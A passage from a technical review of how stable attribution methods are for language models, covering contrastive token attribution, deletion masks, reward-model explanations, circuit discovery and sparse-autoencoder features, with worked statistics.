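Language models contain other operations, such as multiplying one computed quantity by another, and these need their own rules. Tan and colleagues chose a set of rules called AttnLRP. Software can apply the rules by altering how it computes gradients, then multiplying each embedding by its altered gradient. One backward pass scores every token, which makes the method practical for very long prompts. The rules don't strictly conserve relevance, so the scores need not add up to the logit gap.

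The study collected failures from the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) on IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, and from the 4-billion-parameter version on GAIA2.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Share with a clean foil | Average input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with tools | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
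| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four other language models each proposed a position for the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two proposals were within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, but at least two matched exactly in only 56% to 74%. Exact agreement matters because moving the contrast by even one token changes which of the model's choices the attribution explains.

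The foil was the model's highest-ranked alternative that was expected to lead to a correct answer. If the model's top ten contained none, the foil came from a larger model's top ten or, failing that, was chosen by hand. A foil counted as clean only if substituting it led to a correct answer and the logit gap was above 1.

Two annotators then judged whether a heatmap of the token scores showed why the model went wrong. It did in most clean cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. On MATH, many failures remained unexplained even after the team traced relevance through the model's internal layers. In the most common pattern, the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. In the travel plan example, the word "commas" counted against the comma in the 4-billion-parameter model but not in the smallest one.

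According to an appendix, the heatmap gave no clue in 23 of 57 clean cases from the three benchmarks other than GAIA2, which leaves 34 (60%) that it explained. This share is uncertain because the rates in the table imply about 145 clean cases on those benchmarks, not 57.

The judgements were also subjective. Before discussing their criteria, the annotators agreed on 47% to 71% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Afterwards, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases. Someone who knows the right answer can often find a plausible cause in a heatmap. Mixing in heatmaps with shuffled scores would show how often that happens.

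A masking test on 60 failures relies less on judgement. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens one by one until the model no longer ranked the wrong token first. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with another version of relevance propagation and 3.7 with plain gradients. AttnLRP therefore found influential tokens efficiently, although masking counts as successful even if the model then ranks another wrong token first. The average for randomly chosen tokens would make these numbers easier to interpret.

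### Which failures the selection leaves out

About 21% of the 926 failures had a clean foil. If heatmaps explained 60% of those, they explained about 13% of all 926.

The team excluded about two-thirds of all failures on IFEval and GAIA2 because it found no valid foil, and 43% on EvalPlus because nobody could identify the first wrong token. A clean case is one that a single substitution can repair, so a mistake that builds up over many steps rarely qualifies. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps in such cases.

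The minimum gap of 1 removed another 13% of the MATH failures. It protects against numerical rounding, which can shift a logit difference by about 0.5. But it also removes near ties, where a new fine-tuning seed is most likely to change the model's choice. Stability measured on the remaining cases may therefore be higher than it is for failures in general.

Selection also complicates the study's comparison of models. Two larger Qwen3 models usually had smaller or negative logit gaps on the IFEval cases that the smallest model failed. Tan and colleagues take these gaps and the matching shifts in the attributions as evidence of genuine improvement. But they chose these cases because the smallest model was clearly wrong, so even another model of the same size would probably do better on them.

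They also followed Olmo-3-7B-Think through its training, using failures from step 1,000 of fine-tuning. The attributions changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, when selection alone would produce the largest drop. A further drop between steps 8,000 and 10,000 is harder to explain by selection. Collecting failures at a late step and looking back at earlier steps would help separate learning from selection.

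### Deleting words at random

Most words appear in only a few texts in a collection, so a binary feature for a word is sparse. Words also occur together, so the problems of rarity and correlation also apply to text. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted tree models on newsgroup posts with up to 1,000 word features. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of posts, although only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10%. The pair that flipped most, "eternal" and "hell", had a correlation of only 0.37, so a screen for correlations above 0.5 would have missed it.

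For a single prompt, however, the analyst can create the data. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Draw many random masks, each of which keeps some parts of the prompt and deletes the rest.
2. Run the model on every shortened prompt and record how probable it makes the original response.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which parts were present. Its coefficients are the attributions.

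For a contrast, the analyst records the logit gap in step 2 instead.

The experimenter now sets the prevalence and the correlation. If each token stays with probability p, independently of the others, the formula for a binary feature gives a standard error of

s / √(np(1 − p)),

where n is the number of masks and s is the standard deviation of whatever the linear model can't explain. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, where it equals ¼, and the standard error is then

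s / √(n/4) = 2s/√n.

With 1,000 masks and s = 1, this is 0.06, compared with 0.58 for the guarantee, which only three of 1,000 borrowers had. The presence of one token is also uncorrelated with the presence of another, apart from chance correlations of about 1/√n, or 0.03.

Here, though, s measures interactions, meaning how much the effect of one word depends on which others are present. It doesn't measure noise in outcomes, because the model always gives the same logits for the same shortened prompt, apart from rounding. Prompts with strong interactions need more masks. Long prompts do too, because least squares needs more masks than features. For a GAIA2 prompt with 12,000 tokens, deleting whole sentences is more practical.

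The coefficients describe one model's response to one prompt. They can't show whether the model learned about a word from only a few texts, or whether it would treat the word differently after training on different texts.

### Why more masks do not solve everything

Suppose a model rates a film review that contains the phrase "not bad", and we contrast "positive" with "negative". The logit gap depends on which of the words "not" and "bad" remain in the input.

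| Words kept | Logit gap |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" only | 0 |
| "bad" only | −2 |
| Both | 1 |

The attributions are 1.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "bad" if each word is kept with probability 0.5, and 2.7 and 0.7 if each is kept with probability 0.9. The sign for "bad" changes because the word is usually alone or absent in the first case and usually follows "not" in the second. Both pairs of numbers are exact, so sampling more masks won't reduce the difference between them.

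Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* that averaging a model over random masks multiplies the weight of an interaction among k features by λᵏ, where λ is the probability of keeping each feature. Interactions within longer phrases therefore lose more weight. A three-word interaction retains an eighth of its weight at λ = ½ and 73% at λ = 0.9. Keeping more words preserves more of the meaning, but at λ = 0.9 the standard error rises to 3.3s/√n, and offsetting that increase takes 2.8 times as many masks as at λ = ½.

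Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a check that also reveals strong interactions. For each random mask, they add up the scores of the parts it keeps. They then calculate the rank correlation across masks between these sums and the model's actual probabilities. A low correlation means that separate word scores describe the model's behaviour poorly, even if their standard errors are small. The check should use masks that were not used in the fit.

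Deletion can also produce text unlike what the model normally reads. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered sentence as unnatural if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, deleting the most important tokens made 20% to 81% of sentences unnatural, depending on the method that ranked the tokens. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder made at least 93% unnatural. For a version fine-tuned to classify the same kind of text, neither change made more than 2.3% unnatural. The analyst therefore has to check whether the altered text is unnatural for the model in question.

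Their remedy is a counterfactual test. A second language model, the editor, replaces the highest-scoring tokens with new words meant to change the prediction to the foil. The test starts with 10% of the tokens and adds 10% at a time, up to 50%, until the prediction changes. A lower percentage means that the attribution found tokens with more influence on the prediction. The table shows the averages for the fine-tuned classifier with one of the editors, over 200 texts per dataset.

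| Method | SST-2 (film-review sentences) | IMDB (film reviews) | AG-News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 29.1% | 42.9% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| Gradient × input | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random order | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did no better than a random order. This may reflect the implementation more than the methods, since both used the rescaled subtraction, and integrated gradients averaged only five steps. Gradient norm did best on the film reviews even though it has no sign. A method scores well on this test by finding the places where new words can change the prediction, which doesn't require the direction of the old words' effect. On news topics, all the methods were within about two percentage points of random.

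### What an analyst can redraw without retraining

| Redrawn part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deletion masks | Would another sample of masks give the same scores? |
| Paraphrases of the prompt | Does the result depend on the exact wording? |
| Foils | Does it depend on which reasonable alternative the analyst named? |
| Fine-tuning seeds | Would another fine-tuning run from the same base model give the same result? |

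None of these shows what would happen if the developer retrained the base model. Some also don't apply to every method. For example, relevance propagation uses no masks, so repeating it on the same prompt gives the same scores, which isn't evidence of stability.

When comparing paraphrases, the analyst should first check that the model still prefers the chosen token to the foil, and report how often the preference reverses. Different wordings contain different tokens, so attributions have to be compared over units larger than a token. Tan and colleagues, for example, added up the scores separately for the instruction, the rest of the request and the answer so far, and these totals would also be comparable across paraphrases.

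Tan and colleagues drew three alternative foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong choice stayed the same, a Jaccard index of about 0.60. In a prompt with 54 tokens, two random lists of ten would share about two tokens. But some of the agreement is expected, because every contrast contains the same wrong token and only the foil's contribution changes. Twelve cases are also too few to show how often a new foil changes the explanation completely.

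Jin and colleagues offer a guarantee called soft stability. It starts from the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens and masks the rest. It then restores up to r of the masked tokens at random and estimates how often the predicted class stays the same. The number of random trials needed for an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 trials, whatever the model or the length of the text. Most trials restore close to r tokens, because there are more ways to choose a larger set. With 30 masked tokens and r = 4, 86% of the possible sets contain exactly four tokens.

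For image classifiers, LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient methods. For RoBERTa, a language model that classified tweets, the methods were harder to tell apart. In both cases, the certificate concerns the prediction and doesn't show that the scores would repeat. It also compares each trial with the prediction from the kept tokens alone, so a list of tokens can get a perfect rate even if the model assigns the full text to a different class. To adapt the test to a contrast, an analyst could count how often the chosen token is still more probable than the foil, as it is with the full prompt.

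### Fine-tuning with new seeds

Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on top of a finished model, often takes little enough compute to repeat. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 2,000 film-review sentences with five seeds. They scored each token by the average attention it received, where attention is the weight a model gives to one token when it processes another. They checked whether neighbouring tokens changed order between the five models.

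They counted 14.5% of the neighbouring pairs as unstable, and the rankings of all tokens in a sentence had an average Spearman correlation of 0.96. Training for three passes through the data instead of one gave the same 14.5%. The unstable pairs included "not" and "bad".

The paper reports a flip rate of 60% for "particularly" and "sharp". This is probably the share of model pairs that disagree. If so, two of the five models disagreed with the other three, which is a flip rate of 40%. The reported 40% for "not" and "bad" would then mean that one model disagreed with the other four, a flip rate of 20%. With five models, one disagreeing model is enough to exceed the paper's threshold of 10%.

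In a separate test, Caraker and colleagues added random noise to the attention weights of ten copies of the model, and 88% of neighbouring pairs became unstable. They describe these copies as covering the full range of equally good models, but that would require showing that the noisy copies still predict as well as the original. The noise was also about 20 times larger than the changes from fine-tuning, so the 14.5% is the better estimate of the effect of a new seed.

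Neither result measures the stability of a contrastive attribution, because the average attention to a token involves no foil. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that such averages can be quite inaccurate about the effect of missing tokens. Caraker and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and don't claim that their impossibility theorem covers attention. A direct test would compute the logit gap and its attributions in every fine-tuned model, with the same prompt and foil.

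### Explaining the models that score responses

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. A single score has no clear meaning, but the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt shows which one the reward model scores higher. The lower-scoring response can therefore serve as the foil.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley et al., 2024) rewrites two responses to explain why a reward model prefers one of them. GPT-4o makes the preferred response worse, and the other one better, along each of 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and verbosity. In one example, a student asks for advice about exams. Making the preferred response vaguer lowers its score but leaves it ahead, whereas adding encouragement to cheat reverses the preference.

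Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three reward models and three datasets. It found rewrites that reversed the preference from both sides in 33% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, while two simpler ways of rewriting did so in at most 26%. They also report a "preference flip rate", the share of comparisons in which a rewrite along one attribute reverses the preference, which measures sensitivity to that attribute rather than disagreement between repeated runs.

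Two of the reward models had the same architecture but different training data. When the preferred responses came from a dataset about harmful requests, the two models' rankings of the 15 attributes had a Kendall correlation of only 0.16, compared with 0.60 and 0.71 on the other datasets. Only one model had trained on the data about harmful requests, and it was more sensitive to harmful content. This suggests the method can detect a real difference between models. It also means an explanation of one reward model may not hold for the next version.

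Rewriting keeps the text natural but loses the control that random deletion provides. A response rewritten to be less helpful often becomes less informative too, so the attributes are correlated again. With only one rewrite per attribute, an analyst also can't tell whether the reward model reacted to the attribute or to incidental wording.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) replaces the fixed list with free-text reasons. A language model proposes why one response scored higher than the other, for example because it breaks a solution into ordered steps. To test a reason, another model adds the feature it describes to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The reason passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. The table compares pass rates on 300 new response pairs, with three reasons per pair.

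| Reward model | Jiang and colleagues | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer, three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 21% | 36% | 44–48% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 23% | 35% | 38–41% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 19% | 38% | 43–45% |

RewardExplainer beats the 2024 method by a large margin, but the comparison favours it. He et al. trained it to prefer reasons that had passed this same kind of test. Before that training, its pass rates were between 25% and 40%. Even after it, more than half of its reasons failed in at least one direction. The 2024 method, meanwhile, was designed to find rewrites that reverse a preference, whereas here GPT-4o picked three attributes from the method's list.

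Two other results support the claim that the reasons are informative. A judge given only the reasons identified the reward model's preferred response in 82% to 92% of cases, compared with 72% to 74% for the 2024 method. He and colleagues also used the explainer to find superficial features that RM-Mistral-7B rewarded, such as padding and polished wording, and retrained the model on examples where the worse response had them. Its score on a test of resistance to such features rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so the explanations account for only about 2.5 points of the gain. The extra gain was 3.1 and 0.4 points for the other two reward models.

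The pass rates don't measure whether the explainer would give the same reasons if it were run again. An analyst could test this by running it several times on the same two responses, matching reasons that mean the same thing, and generating new rewrites for each. A reason that appears in most runs and usually passes has much better support than one that passed once.

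## Circuits and learned features inside language models

Deleting or rewriting words shows what a model responds to, but not which of its internal parts produce the response. Researchers look for those parts mainly by identifying circuits and training sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and the connections between them that researchers believe carries out a task. A sparse autoencoder is a network that expresses a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time.

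When a lender refits its model, the data columns stay the same and only their scores can change. In a language model, the analysis itself selects the connections or creates the features, so a second run can change which ones are scored as well as their scores.

### How contrasting prompts score a connection

A standard test task gives the model a prompt such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Anna". A contrasting prompt replaces the second "Ben" with "Carl", which removes the clue that rules out Ben. The output to explain is the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben", so "Ben" is the foil, and the contrasting prompt supplies the reference values. Circuit discovery then works as follows:

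1. Run both prompts and store the signal on every connection.
2. Run the first prompt again, but give one connection the signal it had under the contrasting prompt.
3. Record the change in the logit gap as that connection's score. If the gap falls from 3.0 to 2.2, the score is −0.8.
4. Average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the connections with the largest absolute averages.

GPT-2 small, the language model in most of these studies, has 32,491 such connections, so replacing them one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) approximates all the scores at once by multiplying the change in each signal by the gradient of the logit gap. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

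### Redrawing the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification (choosing which of two names completes a sentence), subject-verb agreement, and completing a date range with a later year.

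One study ran EAP-IG on each of 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts. It also tested new prompts from a generator, and paraphrases. It measured the overlap between two circuits as the Jaccard index of their connections, and circuit error as the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different prediction from the full model.

The published averages cover eight model-task pairs for the first two tests but only five for the paraphrasing test, which left out verb agreement. The last two columns below average the published results over the five pairs common to all the tests.

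| What changed | Overlap, published | Circuit error, published | Overlap, same five | Circuit error, same five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Newly generated prompts | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest an overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Only the GPT-2 small circuit for verb agreement met it, with an overlap of 1.00, and that circuit has only one connection. This threshold is also very strict for small circuits. With the standard settings, the Llama circuits for the names task have seven connections, and two such circuits that share six of them have an overlap of 6/8, or 0.75.

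The circuits were poor substitutes for the full model even before resampling, perhaps because they contain at most 26 connections. On the original prompts, the standard settings give errors within 0.02 of the bootstrap average for every model and task. The circuit error of 0.440, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that circuits don't generalise to small changes in the data, is therefore weaker evidence of instability than it seems.

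It is also odd that bootstrap samples, which stand in for new data, disagree more than newly generated prompts do. This suggests the original and generated prompts differ in some other way, such as their number or content.

Scores vary a lot between prompts. For GPT-2 small, exact scores typically had a standard deviation of about half their mean, and with EAP it often exceeded the mean. Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 10% of the mean. But the circuit can still change from sample to sample, because it includes only the connections that score above a cut-off. If the last connection included scores 2% more than the first one left out, and their errors are independent, the two swap places in about 44% of 100-prompt samples. This is a near tie like the one in the lending example, except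 that here the lower-scoring connection is left out of the explanation instead of dropping one rank.

Changing the method had an even larger effect than redrawing prompts. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, seven versions of the method produced circuits for the date task that overlapped with the most typical circuit by as little as 0.09. Six of the seven had practically the same circuit error, so an analyst can't use the error to decide which circuit to believe.

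### New samples, new wording and single prompts

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of variation in circuit discovery: between samples of prompts, between wordings, and between single prompts. A new method, CEAP, reduces the variation between samples by changing how the gradients are averaged.

Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path between the two prompts, raising the output by 2, and then stays constant while the gradient drops to zero. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1, giving a score of 1. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the signal's change at that step and adds the results, giving 2, the actual effect.

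For each task, the team drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits each method found from each set. CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's overall, and often more, and were no less faithful. Four sets give only six pairs, which aren't independent, so small differences between the methods mean little.

The circuit found for a task can depend on how the prompt is worded. Wu and colleagues computed circuits for single verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, and the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can be worded in countless ways. But their 30 templates formed only two clear groups, so a few circuits might cover many wordings.

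Both this result and the high overlap under paraphrasing in the table above can be true, although they seem contradictory. Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, so if every dataset contains the same mix of wordings, the average circuit can be stable even though it matches no single prompt, much like an average over models that use different features.

Wu and colleagues consider the variation between single prompts largely benign. The usual measure divides by the size of the model's own behaviour:

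unfaithfulness = |1 − circuit's effect / model's effect|.

Unfaithfulness is the absolute gap between the change in the model's output and the change in the circuit's, divided by the size of the model's change. If the contrast between two prompts changes the model's output by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, the gap is 0.20 and the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.20, but the unfaithfulness is 20. In the data, extreme unfaithfulness values occurred mostly where the model's change was close to zero, whereas the gap itself tended to be larger where the model's change was large.

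The extreme values can fairly be called benign, but not everything behind them is. On prompts with weak effects, the connections outside the circuit also carried a larger share of the total score, so the circuit explains proportionally less of the model's behaviour on those prompts.

### What Certified Circuits guarantee

A bootstrap estimates typical variation, whereas *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) looks for components that stay in the circuit under any small change to the dataset. Its procedure works with any discovery algorithm. It runs the algorithm 1,000 times, deleting each example with probability p in every run. It certifies a component as "in" if the evidence shows that more than a share τ of such runs would include it, and as "out" if the evidence shows that more than τ would exclude it. Otherwise it abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

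The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence and covers up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, whatever the new examples contain. The radius is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The default for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, gives r = 1.

According to the theorem, the decision on a certified component stays the same within this radius. However, the formula only guarantees that the share of runs that include the component stays above one half, not that it stays above τ. A run deletes all r changed examples with probability pʳ, which leaves the same examples in both datasets, so the share can change by at most 1 − pʳ.

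Suppose an algorithm always includes a connection unless one odd example is in the data. On the original data, every run includes the connection, so the procedure certifies it. If the odd example replaces another one, the connection appears only in the 60% of runs that delete the odd example. That is still a majority, but it is below the 95% needed for certification, so the procedure abstains. The formula guarantees that a certified component keeps its majority, but not that it stays certified.

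Certification also made circuits smaller. On three GPT-2 tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 38% to 75% fewer connections. Anani and colleagues report results for the best values of p and τ on each task, which probably makes certified circuits look somewhat better in the comparison.

The guarantee doesn't cover the changes in a typical bootstrap. The largest radius in the paper is 59, but a bootstrap sample of 1,000 prompts leaves out several hundred of them. By the formula, even a radius of 59 requires deleting at least 98.8% of the examples in every run. The guarantee also doesn't apply if another analyst removes signals differently or uses another output measure.

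### Settings that new prompts leave unchanged

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested how much such choices matter. The study fixed its analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on GPT-2 small and the task with the names. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers responsible, similar to what a company might file under the EU's AI Act.

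Pairs of combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. About 48% of the circuits pointed to early layers and 44% to late ones. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, but this partly reflects their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections that lies entirely inside one of 1,000 has an overlap of 1%. In a fairer comparison, using circuits of equal size and only their layers, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 38% for random circuits.

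Fixing the sample of prompts lowered the 73% by less than 0.1 percentage points, whereas fixing the measure of circuit quality lowered it to 59%. New prompts may still have some effect, because removing a small source of disagreement hardly changes the total when six other settings vary freely. But an analyst who resamples prompts while keeping the other settings fixed would miss most of the disagreement that Mahale found.

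One response is to keep only the connections that survive many pruning settings. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, computes the connections for a single prompt once and then prunes them with different thresholds. The circuits from nine combinations of thresholds overlapped by about a third on average. In a test with 25 combinations, connections that survived every time had about 70 times the average influence of those that survived only once. The thresholds partly cause this difference, because they keep the most influential connections.

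In a separate, more informative test on 20 prompts, Parekh copied the activations of the surviving components from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Copying these components moved the output 57% as far as copying all the components kept at one or more thresholds, while copying the same number of random components moved it 20% as far. Parekh varied only the thresholds, so a surviving connection might still disappear if the prompt were reworded or signals were removed in another way.

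### Features that depend on the training seed

An analyst can also retrain the autoencoder from new random starting weights, as Paulo and Belrose (2025) did in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each feature has one direction for reading it from the activations and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the reading directions matched and the writing directions matched, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

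Only 30% of features were shared between training runs of an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for a smaller autoencoder with about 33,000 features on Pythia 160M. Even with nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. Some of these unmatched features had clear meanings, so a single training run can miss features that an analyst would want to know about.

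In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures don't conflict with the 30% because the autoencoders were much smaller, and the test compared only the writing directions and let several features match the same counterpart.

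Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Their automatically generated descriptions more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Masking unstable features did far less harm to the reconstruction of activations and to next-token prediction than masking stable ones, although four times as many were masked, more than enough to offset their lower frequency.

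Low frequency doesn't cause instability here the way it did for the guarantee. Each autoencoder trained on a billion tokens, so a feature active on 0.18% of them has about 1.8 million "yes" cases. All runs used the same tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

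The share of unstable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. One that penalizes total activation, instead of fixing the number of active features, had only 0.3% unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the main version.

A control experiment on a GPT-2 model with random weights supports using stability to check whether a feature is real. Few features in that model were stable, but automatic descriptions of them could still score well, so a high-scoring description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

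### Recurring subspaces and group totals

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space. For example, three perpendicular features can be rotated together by 60 degrees around the line that makes equal angles with all three. Each new feature then has a cosine similarity of at most 0.67 with any old one, so none counts as a match. But the two sets span the same three-dimensional space and can describe the same activations.

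In the GPT-2 autoencoders, the main directions of one run's unstable features captured nearly as much of a second run's unstable features as the second run's own main directions did. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one run worked about as well in others.

However, the region's effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the activation space, or roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction, so that is the baseline for judging the overlap.

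An artificial dataset shows that shared subspaces can produce this kind of instability. The dataset had 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

This resembles the stable total of income and savings, where refits changed the split but hardly the sum. The comparison fails in several respects:

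- The total was an amount, 1.00 point between two applicants. A subspace is a set of directions, and its recurrence doesn't show that the features inside it make the same combined contribution to a particular output.
- Income and savings existed before anyone fitted a model, so every refit divided credit between the same two columns. Each new autoencoder creates its own features.
- Income and savings rise and fall together. Features that share a subspace need not be active on the same tokens.
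- An applicant can understand "income and savings together". Nobody can name a region with more than 400 dimensions.

An analyst could test whether the total is stable by removing the shared subspace from the activations for one prompt, recording the change in the logit gap, and repeating this with the subspace from each run.

*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a result that is closer to a group total. The method uses contrasting examples to find a circuit of autoencoder features, then averages the features' directions into a vector that steers the model's behaviour. Across two draws of examples on Gemma-2-2B, the circuits' connections overlapped by 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. The steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97 respectively, and their effects on behaviour were also similar. Sycophancy therefore had the more stable vector despite its less stable connections.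 Two draws are very few, but the result suggests that a circuit can be reliable for steering a model even when its list of connections isn't reliable as an explanation.

### "Reasoning features" chosen by contrast

Researchers also use contrast to select features. To find the features behind a model's reasoning, they often compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on other text and keep the features that differ most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it, such as "wait".

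They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted a few of the words or short phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary web text. Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, depending on the combination.

That range includes weak responses, with d as low as 0.2, and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 combinations detailed in the main text, an average of 44% of features responded strongly (d of at least 0.8) and 26% hardly responded.

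Ma and colleagues examined 248 of the features that had hardly responded. A language model proposed what each feature might detect, then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased solutions so that they should not activate it. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. The test was strict, with up to ten rounds of attempts to find counterexamples, and the result is hard to interpret without a known reasoning feature that passes the same test. The results also do not settle whether reasoning is spread over many features.

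One possible cause is the penalty autoencoders place on active features. Suppose a recurring cue has strength 1 along one direction, while the rest of the reasoning has a total strength of 1 spread randomly over 100 directions, or about 0.1 in each. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from every coefficient and stops at zero, the cue keeps 0.8, or 64% of its squared strength, while the rest keeps about 1%. This calculation follows a simplified model from the paper. The model motivates the test but doesn't prove that real autoencoders behave this way.

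Redrawing passages from the same two collections would not have exposed the problem. Suppose a feature detects only the word "wait", which occurs in 40% of the solutions and 5% of the web texts. The feature would have a d of about 0.9, similar to the averages in the study. With 1,000 passages of each kind, the difference of 35 percentage points is about 20 times its standard error. Nearly every bootstrap sample would therefore select the feature again, even though the label "reasoning" is wrong.

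| Passage | Feature for reasoning | Feature for "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with "wait" | active | active |
| Neither | inactive | inactive |
| "Wait" without reasoning | inactive | active |
| Reasoning without "wait" | active | inactive |

Only the last two rows can distinguish the two explanations. Averaging over the original collections mixes all four rows in fixed proportions, and resampling barely changes them. The analyst therefore has to compare the rows directly or write new passages for the last two, as Ma and colleagues did by inserting words and paraphrasing solutions.

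## What a stable attribution does and does not show

A bootstrap would select the "wait" feature almost every time, yet anyone who called it a reasoning feature would be wrong. The step from a stable result to a conclusion about a model, or about borrowers, runs through four statements:

1. The attribution comes out the same each time an analyst repeats the analysis.
2. So it isn't sampling noise.
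3. So it reflects what the model computes.
4. So it reflects how the world works.

Each "so" needs evidence that the statement before it doesn't supply.

### From repetition to signal

Repeating an analysis rules out noise only from the parts that the analyst redrew. Even bootstrapping the training data can make noise look stable, because every sample is drawn from the same cases. If a feature has no effect but its estimate happens to lie 1.96 standard errors above zero, the estimate will be positive in about 97.5% of bootstrap samples. The estimate for a single feature with no effect is at least that far from zero, in either direction, in 5% of datasets. With seven independent features that have no effect, at least one estimate is that far from zero in about 30% of datasets.

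In *Efficacy and neuroprotective effects of tetramethylpyrazine in animal models*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) review experiments on a drug for spinal cord injury. They trained boosted trees on 28 results to predict the size of the drug's effect on movement from seven characteristics of the experiments. They drew 1,000 bootstrap samples. Injury level was among the top three features by SHAP in 91.3% of them, and the animals' sex in 89.5%. Three features chosen at random would include any given one 43% of the time.

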